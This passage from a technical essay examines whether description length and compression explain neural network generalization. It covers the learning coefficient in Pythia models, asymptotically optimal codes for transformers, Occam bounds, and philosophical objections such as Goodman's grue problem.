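The same paper tests whether practical compression follows the learning coefficient. The researchers used language models from the Pythia family, which all trained on the same text in the same order. The models had 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and the researchers tested them at several stages between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. To estimate the learning coefficient, they let the weights wander randomly near their trained values and measured the average rise in loss. They then compressed each model and recorded how much compression raised its loss by 0.5.

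| Compression method | Relation to the estimated learning coefficient |
|---|---|
| Rounding weights, with the range of values chosen to minimize the loss | Models with higher estimates needed more levels; straight-line fits had $R^2$ of 0.98 or more over selected stages |
| Rounding weights, with the range set by the largest weight | Same direction, but poorer straight-line fits |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Models with higher estimates mostly had to keep more parameters; the relation flattened late in training for the largest model |
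| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Models with higher estimates mostly tolerated less noise |
| Adding equal noise to all weights | No clear relation |
| Deleting attention heads, then retraining | Results too irregular to compare |

An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a line. The researchers suggest that equal noise gave an unclear result because the weights changed in size during training.

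The agreement across several methods is encouraging, but training time may explain much of it. For most of the models, the estimated coefficient rises steadily during training, and plotting compressibility against the training step gives similar curves. Any other quantity that rises steadily during training would also correlate with compressibility. Comparing models at the same step would be a stricter test. However, the estimates also depend on the settings of the estimation procedure, in ways the researchers don't yet fully understand, so they focused on comparing stages of a single model with the same settings throughout.

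The experiments also provide little evidence about absolute lengths. An informal argument in the paper predicts that rounding needs about $\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ bits per weight. The logarithm of the number of levels, rather than the number itself, would then rise linearly with $\lambda$. The estimates of $\lambda$ are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. With $\lambda = 500$, a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives half a millionth of a bit per weight, whereas rounding each weight separately to even two levels takes one bit.

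Part of the discrepancy may come from the estimates, which the paper describes as unrealistic for large networks. Another part comes from the argument, which compares only the volumes of a grid cell and the near-optimal region. A region like the one for $|ab| \le t$ has long, thin arms, so a square cell of the same area doesn't fit inside it.

### The probability of a function under random weights

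Mingard and colleagues measure the probability that a network with random starting weights computes a given function. This measure is closely related to a volume code. The prior is the distribution of starting weights, and a weight setting counts only if it gives exactly the same answers as the function on a chosen set of inputs.

The training procedure already includes this prior, so nobody has to invent one to measure description length. But engineers can choose among several starting distributions, and the choice affects how well the trained networks generalize. Direct sampling is also infeasible for realistic tasks. If the correct labelling of the MNIST training set took 4,100 bits under such a code, someone would need about $2^{4{,}100}$ random networks to see it once. Training also adjusts the weights step by step rather than drawing random networks until one fits, so the distribution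 of trained networks may differ from that of random networks that happen to fit.

Neither volume nor probability under random weights explains why the functions they favor should suit real tasks. In the model with $c = a^3$, for example, a large share of weight space maps to coefficients near zero. This helps if most features are irrelevant and hurts if most of them matter, but the map from weights to functions is the same in both cases.

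Grünwald answers a similar complaint about Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. He treats it as a strategy for small samples, not a claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. If the set of candidates is small relative to the data, the chosen hypothesis's fit to the data is a good guide to its future performance, even when the truth is very complex. This is a good reason to restrict the candidates, but it doesn't favor one set over another of the same size, and a hypothesis chosen from a bad set will reliably predict badly.

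The learning coefficient has a more direct link to generalization. Suppose a learner averages predictions over all weight settings, weighting each by its prior probability and its fit to the data. According to singular learning theory, after $n$ training examples its expected excess loss on a new example is about $\lambda/n$ nats. With $\lambda = 500$ and 50,000 examples, that is 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits. A low learning coefficient therefore implies good predictions from such a learner. But the coefficient depends on the task. A low value for photographs means that a relatively large share of the architecture's weight space gives functions that label photographs well, and explaining why requires facts about both photographs and the architecture.

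## Is there an optimal code for transformers?

Another way to measure a network is by the length of the shortest program that computes its function or writes out its weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber tried this in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997). He used the universal prior of Solomonoff prediction instead of choosing a prior over weights. His method searches for short programs that write a network's weights. It limits each program's running time, and longer programs get less.

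Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020) repeated two of his experiments in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*. In one, a network with 100 inputs and 100 weights has to count how many of its inputs are 1. The correct solution sets every weight to 1, but many other settings also fit the three training examples. The search tries programs that write the weights and run on a machine with 13 instructions. Among programs of up to four numbers, it found two that fit the examples, and both solve the task for all inputs. One is 1, 1, 2, 0. The first two numbers write the content of memory cell 1, which is 1, as the next weight, and the last two jump back to the start.

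At four bits per number, this program takes 16 bits, whereas 100 weights of 32 bits take 3,200. The length depends on the instructions, and the program would need two more numbers if the machine had only its conditional jump. Piepenbrock and Brugman note that the choice of instructions can also affect the search considerably. In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber later replaced this kind of language with one they considered more natural, which describes the weights by frequencies. This suits weights that vary smoothly from one connection to the next.

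Schmidhuber's search was feasible only for toy problems. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* uses a compromise that needs less computation. It measures only the architecture by program length, then adds a fixed number of bits for each separately stored weight. The invariance theorem therefore applies only to the architecture's part of the total, and a million weights at 16 bits each still add 16 million bits.

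### Universal codes and families of codes

Shaw and colleagues looked for a code for transformers that has no such overhead. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, reads a sequence of tokens. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately.

For a two-part code $M$, let $L^*_M(Y \mid X)$ be the shortest total description of labels $Y$ given inputs $X$, over all weight settings. The code is universal if, for every other two-part code $M'$, there is a constant $c$ such that every dataset satisfies

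$$L^*_M(Y \mid X) \le L^*_{M'}(Y \mid X) + c$$

The constant may depend on the two codes but not on the data. A code whose codewords are programs for a universal machine meets this condition, but no code for a transformer of fixed size does.

Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a family of codes $M_R$ for larger and larger transformers. The limit $R = (R_t, R_s)$ allows $R_t$ steps of computation and $R_s$ memory cells. For a reference machine $T$, let $K_{T,R}(f)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes the function $f$ within these limits. The family is asymptotically optimal if

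$$L^*_{M_R}(Y \mid X) \le \min_f \big[K_{T,R}(f) - \log_2 p_f(Y \mid X)\big] + c$$

where $p_f(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that $f$ gives to the labels, and $c$ depends on neither the data nor $R$. Raising the limits admits more programs, so the minimum on the right can only fall or stay the same. As the limits grow, it approaches the shortest total of a universal code, up to a constant.

### A transformer as an interpreter

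To prove that such a family exists, Shaw and colleagues configure a transformer as an interpreter for $T$. They place $R_s$ prompt tokens before the input. The network represents each token by a list of weights, called its embedding. One weight in each prompt token's embedding stores one bit of a program $z$, as +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0.

All the layers have the same weights, and each carries out one step of the machine. Attention reads the symbol at the machine's current position, and the rest of the layer looks up what to write and where to move next. The transformer needs $R_t$ layers for the steps and two more to turn the result into class scores.

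The prior gives probability $2^{-|z|}$ to the weight setting that contains program $z$, where $|z|$ is the program's length in bits. It gives probability zero to every setting that doesn't come from this construction. Sending the network therefore takes exactly $|z|$ bits, and the inequality holds with $c = 0$.

This construction proves that such a code exists, but no one would use the code in practice. A transformer trained in the usual way would almost certainly have probability zero under it, and so would have no codeword. The interpreter's weights take no bits because sender and receiver both know them beforehand, which in effect makes the reference machine part of the shared protocol.

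Shaw and colleagues also prove that a more practical variational code can be asymptotically optimal. Its prior is a mixture of Gaussians, whose parameters the sender fits to the weights and transmits. For the weights that store the program, the mixture has two very narrow peaks of equal size, at −1 and +1, so each program bit takes one bit to send. Beyond the end of the program, the sender gives the weights the same distribution as the prior, so they take no bits. The layers share the remaining weights, so their number doesn't grow with the limits and they add only a constant to the code length.

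A single Gaussian centered at zero is less efficient. If the weight's own distribution is also Gaussian, getting its sign right 99.9% of the time takes at least 1.7 bits, and getting it wrong only once in a million times takes at least 2.3 bits.

### Bounds for practical codes

Shaw and colleagues then ask how close simpler two-part codes come to $|z|$ bits. They consider three techniques:

- quantization, which restricts weights to a few values
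- adaptive prefix length, which uses only as many prompt tokens as the program needs
- layerwise weight sharing, which gives all layers the same weights

The table gives their upper bounds on the bits for the network, where $O(x)$ means at most a fixed multiple of $x$. The example assumes a program of 1,000 bits, a million memory cells, 1,000 steps, 10,000 weights in each interpreter layer, and 8 bits for every weight without quantization.

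| Techniques used | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All three | $\lvert z\rvert + \log_2 R_s$ | 1,020 bits |
| Adaptive length and shared layers | $O(\lvert z\rvert) + \log_2 R_s$ | 8,020 bits |
| Shared layers only | $O(R_s)$ | 8 million bits |
| None | $O(R_s) + O(R_t)$ | 88 million bits |

The $\log_2 R_s$ bits tell the receiver how long the program is. Without an adaptive length, the sender has to encode all one million prompt embeddings, including the unused ones. Without shared layers, the sender has to encode the interpreter again for each step. The first three rows leave out the constant for a single copy of the interpreter, which would be 80,000 bits at 8 bits per weight, or 80 times the length of the program.

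The bounds also depend on where the transformer stores the program. Engineers usually enlarge transformers by widening their layers, not by adding prompt tokens. If the program is stored in the layers' weights, the width in Shaw and colleagues' construction has to grow in proportion to $|z|$, so the number of weights grows with $|z|^2$. A 1,000-bit program would need on the order of a million weights. Replacing the weight matrices with products of smaller ones wouldn't help much, because the matrices in this construction are too complex. A construction that needs fewer weights might still exist.

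### The parity experiment

Shaw and colleagues tested the mixture code on parity (whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd). They trained transformers with 42 layers on 100,000 sequences of up to 20 symbols, and tested them on sequences of 21 to 40. For comparison, they compiled a simple algorithm into weights. The algorithm goes through the sequence one position per layer and flips its answer at every 1.

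| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the network | Bits for the labels | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | Not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational code | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled by hand | Variational code | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks label every training sequence correctly. Sending the labels without a network would take 100,000 bits. The compiled network reduces this to 870 bits, but the network trained from random weights makes the message 28 times longer than the plain labels.

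The figures for the networks are divergences from the prior, so they don't include the bits needed to encode the prior's parameters. Ten mixtures of three Gaussians, for example, would have 90 parameters and add 2,880 bits at 32 bits per parameter. This is more than the compiled network takes, but far too little to change the ranking.

The result is encouraging because the code gives a much shorter description to a network that has learned the general rule than to one that has learned only to fit short sequences. However, the comparison favors the compiled network, because the compiler uses only a few distinct weight values and a mixture prior encodes such weights in few bits. A network that computes parity correctly up to length 20 and fails beyond it would fit the training labels equally well, and the experiment doesn't rule out that some such network has a description shorter than 870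 bits. The compiled network also doesn't use the prompt tokens or emulate a Turing machine, so the experiment doesn't test the construction in the proof.

The randomly initialized network failed because of optimization. It had the same architecture and objective as the compiled network, and a far better solution existed, but training didn't find it. Replacing the Adam optimizer with plain stochastic gradient descent made the result worse. Encoding the network still took 2.4 million bits, and encoding the labels took another 158,000, more than the labels would take without a network.

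The same problem occurred in a much smaller network, with 148 weights, that only had to copy four binary inputs to its outputs. Weights set by hand gave a total of 99 bits, but the best training run from random weights gave 337. The trained network's prior had merged into one broad peak instead of keeping several narrow ones, which Shaw and colleagues suggest as a possible cause.

The optimizer matters as much as the code in explaining generalization. Even if some network that solves a task has a short description, ordinary training may not find that network or one with a description nearly as short.

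### How much arbitrariness remains

Asymptotic optimality excludes many codes, such as 32 bits per weight or a fixed Gaussian prior, for a reason that doesn't depend on taste.

But infinitely many codes meet this criterion, and their description lengths differ by constants. One can choose another reference machine, store the program elsewhere or use another prior for the interpreter's weights. The reference machine can even have a particular trained network built in. A family of codes based on that machine can describe the built-in network in one bit and still be asymptotically optimal for that machine and, by the invariance theorem, for every other universal machine.

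The guarantee also covers only the shortest total description of a dataset. A universal code may be very wasteful with most weight settings, so Shaw and colleagues warn that it isn't necessarily useful for choosing among networks trained with a different objective. Nearly all the networks whose generalization needs explaining were trained that way.

Shaw and colleagues also acknowledge that real models and datasets are finite, and that the constant becomes negligible only as the data become more complex. For a finite transformer, the condition restricts the codelengths of only some of the functions it can compute. Emulating a Turing machine wastes the transformer's capacity for parallel and numerical computation. They therefore recommend "general and flexible" priors that aren't tailored to one machine. No theorem determines which priors are flexible enough, and they propose to settle this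 by experiment. The analyst therefore still has to use judgment in choosing a code, although from a narrower range.

### When the shortest network provably generalizes

Shaw and colleagues prove that their codes compress well, but not that the shortest network predicts well. In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025) prove that the shortest feedforward ReLU network does predict well when a short program in a simple language produced the labels. The language has whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, if-statements and for-loops, but no arrays or while-loops.

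Suppose the program has $L$ statements and $V$ variables, and no value ever exceeds $B$. Draw $n$ inputs independently from any distribution, label them with the program, and take the network with the shortest description that fits all the labels. Its error rate on new inputs is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n = \frac{c\,L^3V^2\ln B + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

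where $c$ is a fixed constant. Averaged over training sets, the chance of an error on a new input is at most $C L^3V^2\ln B / n$, for another constant $C$.

In the proof, Chatterjee and Sudijono first translate the program into a network whose description has at most $s = L^3V^2\log_2 B$ symbols, up to a constant factor. The shortest description of a network that fits the data can't be longer than this. They then show that the number of networks with descriptions of up to $s$ symbols is at most exponential in $s$. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits all $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With enough examples, it is therefore unlikely that any network with such a short description and so high an error rate fits them all.

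The counting step would work with any reasonable code, but the translation depends on the particular code used. This code represents the weights in binary, using an alphabet of about ten symbols. It includes a notation for "repeat this passage $k$ times", which adds only the binary digits of $k$ to the length. In the translated network, each statement becomes a few layers, and a loop becomes the same block of layers repeated $B+1$ times. With the repeat notation, a loop with a million repetitions needs only about 20 more symbols than a single copy of its block.

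The main example is a program that tests whether a number between 1 and $N$ is prime. It has 11 statements and 9 variables, and its values stay below $N^2$. It tries all pairs of factors and multiplies them by repeated addition, so it has three nested loops. For numbers up to 1,000, the network contains about $10^{18}$ copies of the innermost block. A code that wrote out every layer would make the network's description far too long for the theorem to be informative, while the repeat notation keeps the length proportional to $\ln N$.

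The average error is then at most a constant times $\ln N / n$. About one number in $\ln N$ is prime, so always answering "not prime" has an error rate of $1/\ln N$. The bound falls below this once $n$ is much larger than $(\ln N)^2$, but the number of examples required is large because the constant includes $L^3V^2$, which is about 108,000. Even with $C = 1$, the bound for numbers up to a million requires 41 million examples, more than there are numbers. For numbers up to a trillion, it requires 165 million, a tiny fraction of them. $C$ is above 100 by the estimates in the proof, so the theorem becomes informative only for very large $N$.

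Wrong labels weaken the guarantee further, because the network has to store each one as an exception. Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong and $N$ is a million. Even with the constants set to 1, the bound on the error rate stays above 10% however many examples there are, which is higher than the error rate of always answering "not prime".

Chatterjee and Sudijono acknowledge that their theorem gives no way to find the shortest network except brute-force search, and doesn't cover networks trained by gradient descent. They expect similar theorems to hold for other languages and other measures of description length, as long as short programs become networks with short descriptions. Each theorem would cover a different class of data. Nobody knows a short program in any of these languages that labels photographs. If one existed with 1,000 statements and 100 variables, $L^3V^2$ would be 10 trillion,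 and the bound would be too large to guarantee anything for a training set of 50,000 pictures.

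## If any code fixed in advance gives a valid bound, does the choice matter?

A defender of the description-length explanation can grant that no code is canonical. A standard theorem, often called the Occam bound, uses a network's short description to bound its error on new examples. The theorem holds for any code, as long as the analyst fixed the code before seeing the data.

Suppose the analyst draws $n$ labelled examples independently from one source and trains a network $h$ on them by any method. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

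$$E_{\text{test}}(h) \le E_{\text{train}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $E_{\text{train}}$ is the fraction of training examples that the network gets wrong, and $E_{\text{test}}$ is its probability of error on a new example from the same source. The square root is the margin. The proof takes three steps:

1. For one network chosen before the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that $E_{\text{test}}$ exceeds $E_{\text{train}}$ by $t$ or more to $e^{-2nt^2}$.
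2. Give each network its own margin $t(h)$, chosen so that $e^{-2n\,t(h)^2} = \delta\, 2^{-L(h)}$. Solving for $t(h)$ gives the square root above.
3. The chance that any network at all exceeds its margin is at most the sum of these chances, $\delta \sum_h 2^{-L(h)}$, which is at most $\delta$ by Kraft's inequality.

The last step covers all networks at once, so it also covers the one that training picks after seeing the data. The proof doesn't require the code to favor true or natural hypotheses. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, stresses that the prior need not contain the right network or resemble the preferences of the training method. A poor prior only makes the margin larger. Bounds from two codes can't contradict each other, because each is only an upper limit on the error.

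### What the choice still decides

The table applies the bound to three descriptions of MNIST networks that Blier and Ollivier list, with $\delta = 0.05$.

| Description | Length | Margin with 60,000 examples | Examples needed for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a random subspace | 9,280 bits | 0.23 | 1.3 million |
| Compressed network | 400,000 bits | 1.52 | 55 million |
| 32 bits per weight | 8.6 million bits | 7.05 | 1.2 billion |

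An error rate can't exceed 1, so the last two margins are valid but uninformative. The only informative margin is for the least accurate network, which gets about 10% of the test images wrong. If it also gets 10% of the training images wrong, the bound limits its test error to 33%. The compressed network gets only 1.6% of the test images wrong, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it does better than guessing.

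The code makes the same kind of difference for a single network. Suppose a network for CIFAR-10 has 10,000 weights, each set to one of 16 evenly spaced levels. A code that uses 4 bits per weight gives a margin of 0.53, while one that uses 32 bits per weight gives 1.49. The number of examples needed for a given margin grows almost in proportion to the description length, so the longer code requires about eight times as many examples for the same guarantee.

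Wilson considers the choice of programming language harmless, because a compiler between two languages typically takes at most kilobytes, while datasets can take terabytes. That is reasonable for language models, but on MNIST an extra kilobyte would raise the margin from 0.23 to 0.32.

Even with a good code, this bound is far from the error rates that people want to explain. With 60,000 examples, a margin of 0.01 requires a description of at most 13 bits. For networks that make no training errors, a sharper version limits test error to $(L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/n$. A 9,280-bit description of such a network guarantees a test error below 11%, but guaranteeing 1% requires a description of about 860 bits.

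### Trying several codes

The analyst can fix a list of $m$ codes instead of one. The sender names a code from the list, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits, and then uses it. The combined code satisfies Kraft's inequality, and its length for each network is the shortest length any code on the list gives, plus $\log_2 m$. Trying 1,000 codes adds about 10 bits, which raises the margin of 0.23 by about 0.0001. The list can be infinite if naming code number $i$ takes about $2\log_2 i + 1$ bits.

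This makes much of the worry about arbitrary codes easy to address. An analyst who can't decide between Gaussian and Laplace priors, or between 4 and 32 bits per weight, can include them all and report the shortest result, as long as they write the list before seeing the data.

The bound can fail if the code is chosen after training. Suppose a network has memorized 60,000 random labels in ten classes, so its error on new examples is 90%. If the analyst then designs a code that gives this network a one-bit string, the formula yields a margin of 0.006, which would falsely imply an error below 1%. The proof fails at its second step because each network's margin now depends on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer limits the chance that the gap between training error and true error exceeds the margin. The analyst could legitimately fix in advance a list containing such a code for every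 possible network, but naming the right code would then take about as many bits as sending the network.

Philosophers call a version of this trick the subfamily problem. After seeing the data, one can pick any hypothesis that fits perfectly, however complicated, and put it in a class of its own, so that a rule that trades fit against simplicity would have selected it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, replies that the guarantees concern what will probably happen, as judged before sampling and relative to classes chosen before sampling. Nobody could have expected beforehand that this particular hypothesis would fit. He quotes Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, which concludes that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses" and that what matters is choosing the language independently of the training sample.

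It can be hard to tell whether a code was fixed in advance. Wilson leaves the architecture out of the description by making it part of the prior, which is legitimate if the training labels played no role in choosing it. The choice can draw on knowledge about handwriting from other sources, for example. But researchers have spent years developing architectures and compression methods on CIFAR-10, so these methods may depend on its labels. Choosing one setting from a known list adds only the few bits needed to name it, but we can't count the bits for methods chosen by a whole field because nobody has listed the alternatives.

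### The case for length as an explanation

The bound is stronger evidence than its looseness suggests, because any one code can give short strings to only a few networks. If 60,000 labels in ten classes are random, the chance that any network with a string of 9,280 bits or fewer matches them all is below $2^{-190{,}000}$. An analyst who finds such a network has therefore found real structure in the labels, even if the code is odd.

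Wilson argues that large networks generalize because they combine a very flexible set of functions with a soft preference for compressible ones, and that a polynomial of degree 150 does the same if training penalizes its higher-order terms more heavily. Such a polynomial can fit pure noise exactly and still follow a simple pattern when the data have one.

He cites a test from Zhang and colleagues, under which a measure that comes out the same for true and random labels can't explain generalization. Measures of what a whole model class can fit fail this test because the class is the same in both cases, but description length passes. Dziugaite and Roy computed a closely related bound for MNIST networks in 2017, and it was informative for the true labels but not for random ones.

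Wilson also suggests computing the bound by training a network, measuring its training error, and using the size of the stored file as the description length. Marking where a 9,280-bit file ends adds about 26 bits. Later bounds are much tighter than the MNIST example. For a network with millions of weights, Lotfi and colleagues bounded the error on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence. To match that, the simple formula above would need a description of less than 4,000 bits, even with no training errors.

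Lotfi, Finzi and others have since extended such bounds to language models with billions of weights. They had to change both the theorem and the loss, because tokens in a text are not independent and the loss on a single token has no upper limit. Wilson reports that these bounds can become tighter as models grow, because larger models can compress to smaller sizes after training. A bound that counted weights would become looser.

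### The case that the match does the work

The proof of the Occam bound uses only the number of networks with short strings. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, recounts that Judea Pearl made this point in 1978. Pearl connected the credibility of a hypothesis to its simplicity in a language, but noted that any other set of equally many hypotheses would have given the same results. Herrmann later turned this into an "anti-Occam" algorithm, which chooses from a small set of complicated hypotheses and has the same guarantee.

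Suppose a file format allows $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different networks and some ordinary code assigns each a string. Before seeing any data, the analyst randomly shuffles the strings among the networks. Kraft's inequality still holds and the bound is just as valid. But the chance that the trained network receives a string of 9,280 bits or fewer is below $2^{-990{,}000}$, so the margin will almost certainly be useless. The ordinary code gives an informative bound only because it happens to give a short string to a network that labels these pictures well.

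Nelson Goodman raised the underlying problem in 1955. In his example, an emerald is "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has yet observed it and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the next one. Which word seems simpler depends on the vocabulary one starts with. The definition of "grue" mentions observation, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if observed, otherwise green) would have to mention observation to define "green". Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* models its "natural" and "gruesome" machines on this puzzle. What counts as simple differs between the two machines because they have different basic operations.

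Suppose network A reads all digits correctly. Network B agrees with A on every picture taken before a certain date and misreads every later one. All the training pictures were taken before that date. The analyst fixes two languages in advance, one with A's rule as a basic command and the other with B's, so both networks get small margins. Both guarantees can hold because they concern new pictures from the same source as the training pictures, and pictures taken after the date are not from that source. The assumption of an unchanging source therefore protects the bound from this version of grue. Sterkenburg notes that this assumption already works like a principle that nature is uniform.

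Suppose instead that B misreads pictures with a certain stray mark, which one picture in 1,000 has. About 60 of the training pictures then have the mark, and B's mistakes on them lengthen its corrections. An exception is likely to go unnoticed in the training data only if it is rare, and then it hardly affects the average error. Goodman's problem remains for individual pictures and for changes in the source. If A and B both fit the training data but disagree about one new picture, only the language, not the bound, gives a reason to prefer one of them.

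### Whether the disagreement fades

Defenders of Solomonoff prediction hope that more data will make the choice of universal machine irrelevant. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter even argue that Solomonoff's method essentially solves the problem of induction. Neth points out that although predictors based on different universal machines converge, no algorithm can compute them, and the computable approximations we could use instead need not converge.

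The argument rests on a construction by Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, he builds a sequence in which each symbol is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, yet the predictor never does better than guessing on it. Another computable predictor may learn the same sequence easily. In Neth's simplest example, one predictor always gives both symbols a probability of 1/2, while another gives zero a probability of 1 from the start. Their predictions never converge on a sequence of zeros. Sterkenburg concludes from Putnam's construction that no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

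Every code whose lengths a researcher can calculate is on the computable side of the dilemma. This doesn't affect the Occam bound, which doesn't require codes to agree. For a fixed network, the margin under any code shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows, because the network's length stays the same. But researchers usually train larger networks when they have more data, and then the difference between the lengths two codes assign to a network can grow as fast as the dataset.

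### What each side would have to show

The philosopher John Norton concludes from arguments like Goodman's that talk of simplicity stands in for specific background facts, and that a preference for short descriptions works only where the language suits the domain. Sterkenburg agrees that the guarantees depend on the language but denies that this makes the preference pointless.

He compares the possible gains and losses. Suppose there are 100 nested classes of hypotheses, with capacities from 1 to 100. Capacity here is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class can label in every possible way. Choosing from the largest class without any preference gives an error term proportional to $\sqrt{100 + \ln(1/\delta)}$. Penalizing larger classes adds $\ln 100$, or 4.6, under the square root, but replaces the 100 with the capacity of the smallest class that contains the best hypothesis.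 With $\delta = 0.05$, the error term falls by 44% if that capacity is 25 and rises by only 2% if it is 100.

An analyst can make the same bet with codes by putting one bit in front of each description to choose between a favorite code and the plain 32-bit code. The resulting description is at most one bit longer than it would be in the plain code, and it may be millions of bits shorter. This is a good reason to bet on some code, whatever one believes about the world. But a speaker of the grue language can bet on a different code and also add at most one bit, so the argument can't explain why one of the two bets gives shorter descriptions.

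To turn the guarantee into an explanation, Wilson's side would have to show that the codes behind the bounds were independent of the training labels, that the bounds come close to the observed errors, and that length distinguishes networks that fit equally well but generalize differently. An upper bound on error can't show the last of these alone, since a network with a long description may still predict well, as the compressed MNIST network does. Yang and colleagues, who derive a bound of this kind from the regret, note that such bounds don't settle how to measure the description length. The bound also takes the trained network as given, so it doesn't explain why training found a compressible one. Wilson suggests that compressible solutions fill most of the suitable weight space, and cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until some fit the training data. The resulting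 networks generalized competitively with trained ones.

The other side would have to define the match between code and world in a way that can be tested before training. Otherwise "the code matches the world" only restates that the network has a short description and predicts well. Shuffling the pixels in images would provide such a test for convolutional networks. If their descriptions become longer and their predictions worse, the arrangement of the pixels explains both changes, and the longer description is a result of the mismatch rather than its cause.

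Wilson explains the match by arguing that both neural networks and naturally occurring data tend toward low Kolmogorov complexity. He cites Goldblum and colleagues, who used convolutional networks designed for images to derive informative bounds for tabular data. This is a claim about the world that goes beyond the Occam bound. It also assumes that complexity is measured in an ordinary programming language, since the same data would look complex in a sufficiently strange one. Both sides rely on a fact about real data, and they differ mainly on whether "low complexity in ordinary languages" describes that fact well enough.

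### Whether rival explanations escape

The objection applies to other explanations of generalization too. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos remarked that classical learning theory helps only if "by good fortune" a member of the chosen class fits the data. A Bayesian needs a suitable prior. Explanations that appeal to flat regions of weight space depend on how the architecture turns weights into functions, and Wilson acknowledges that one can construct flatter solutions that don't generalize better. Sterkenburg attributes these limits to the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that every learning algorithm fails in some situations where another succeeds.

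An objection that applies to every explanation gives no reason to prefer a rival to description length. It does show that each explanation needs an additional premise about the data, and some of these premises are easier to check than others. Convolutional networks rely on the premise that moving a digit a few pixels to the left doesn't change which digit it is, and anyone can confirm this without training a network. The premise behind a description-length explanation is that the labels have a short description in the chosen code. Usually the only way to confirm this is to find such a description by training a network and compressing it.

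Sterkenburg emphasizes that capacity has an advantage over description length because it doesn't depend on the language used to describe individual hypotheses. But for large networks that can fit any labels, capacity can't distinguish true labels from random ones, and description length can do so only after someone has chosen a code.
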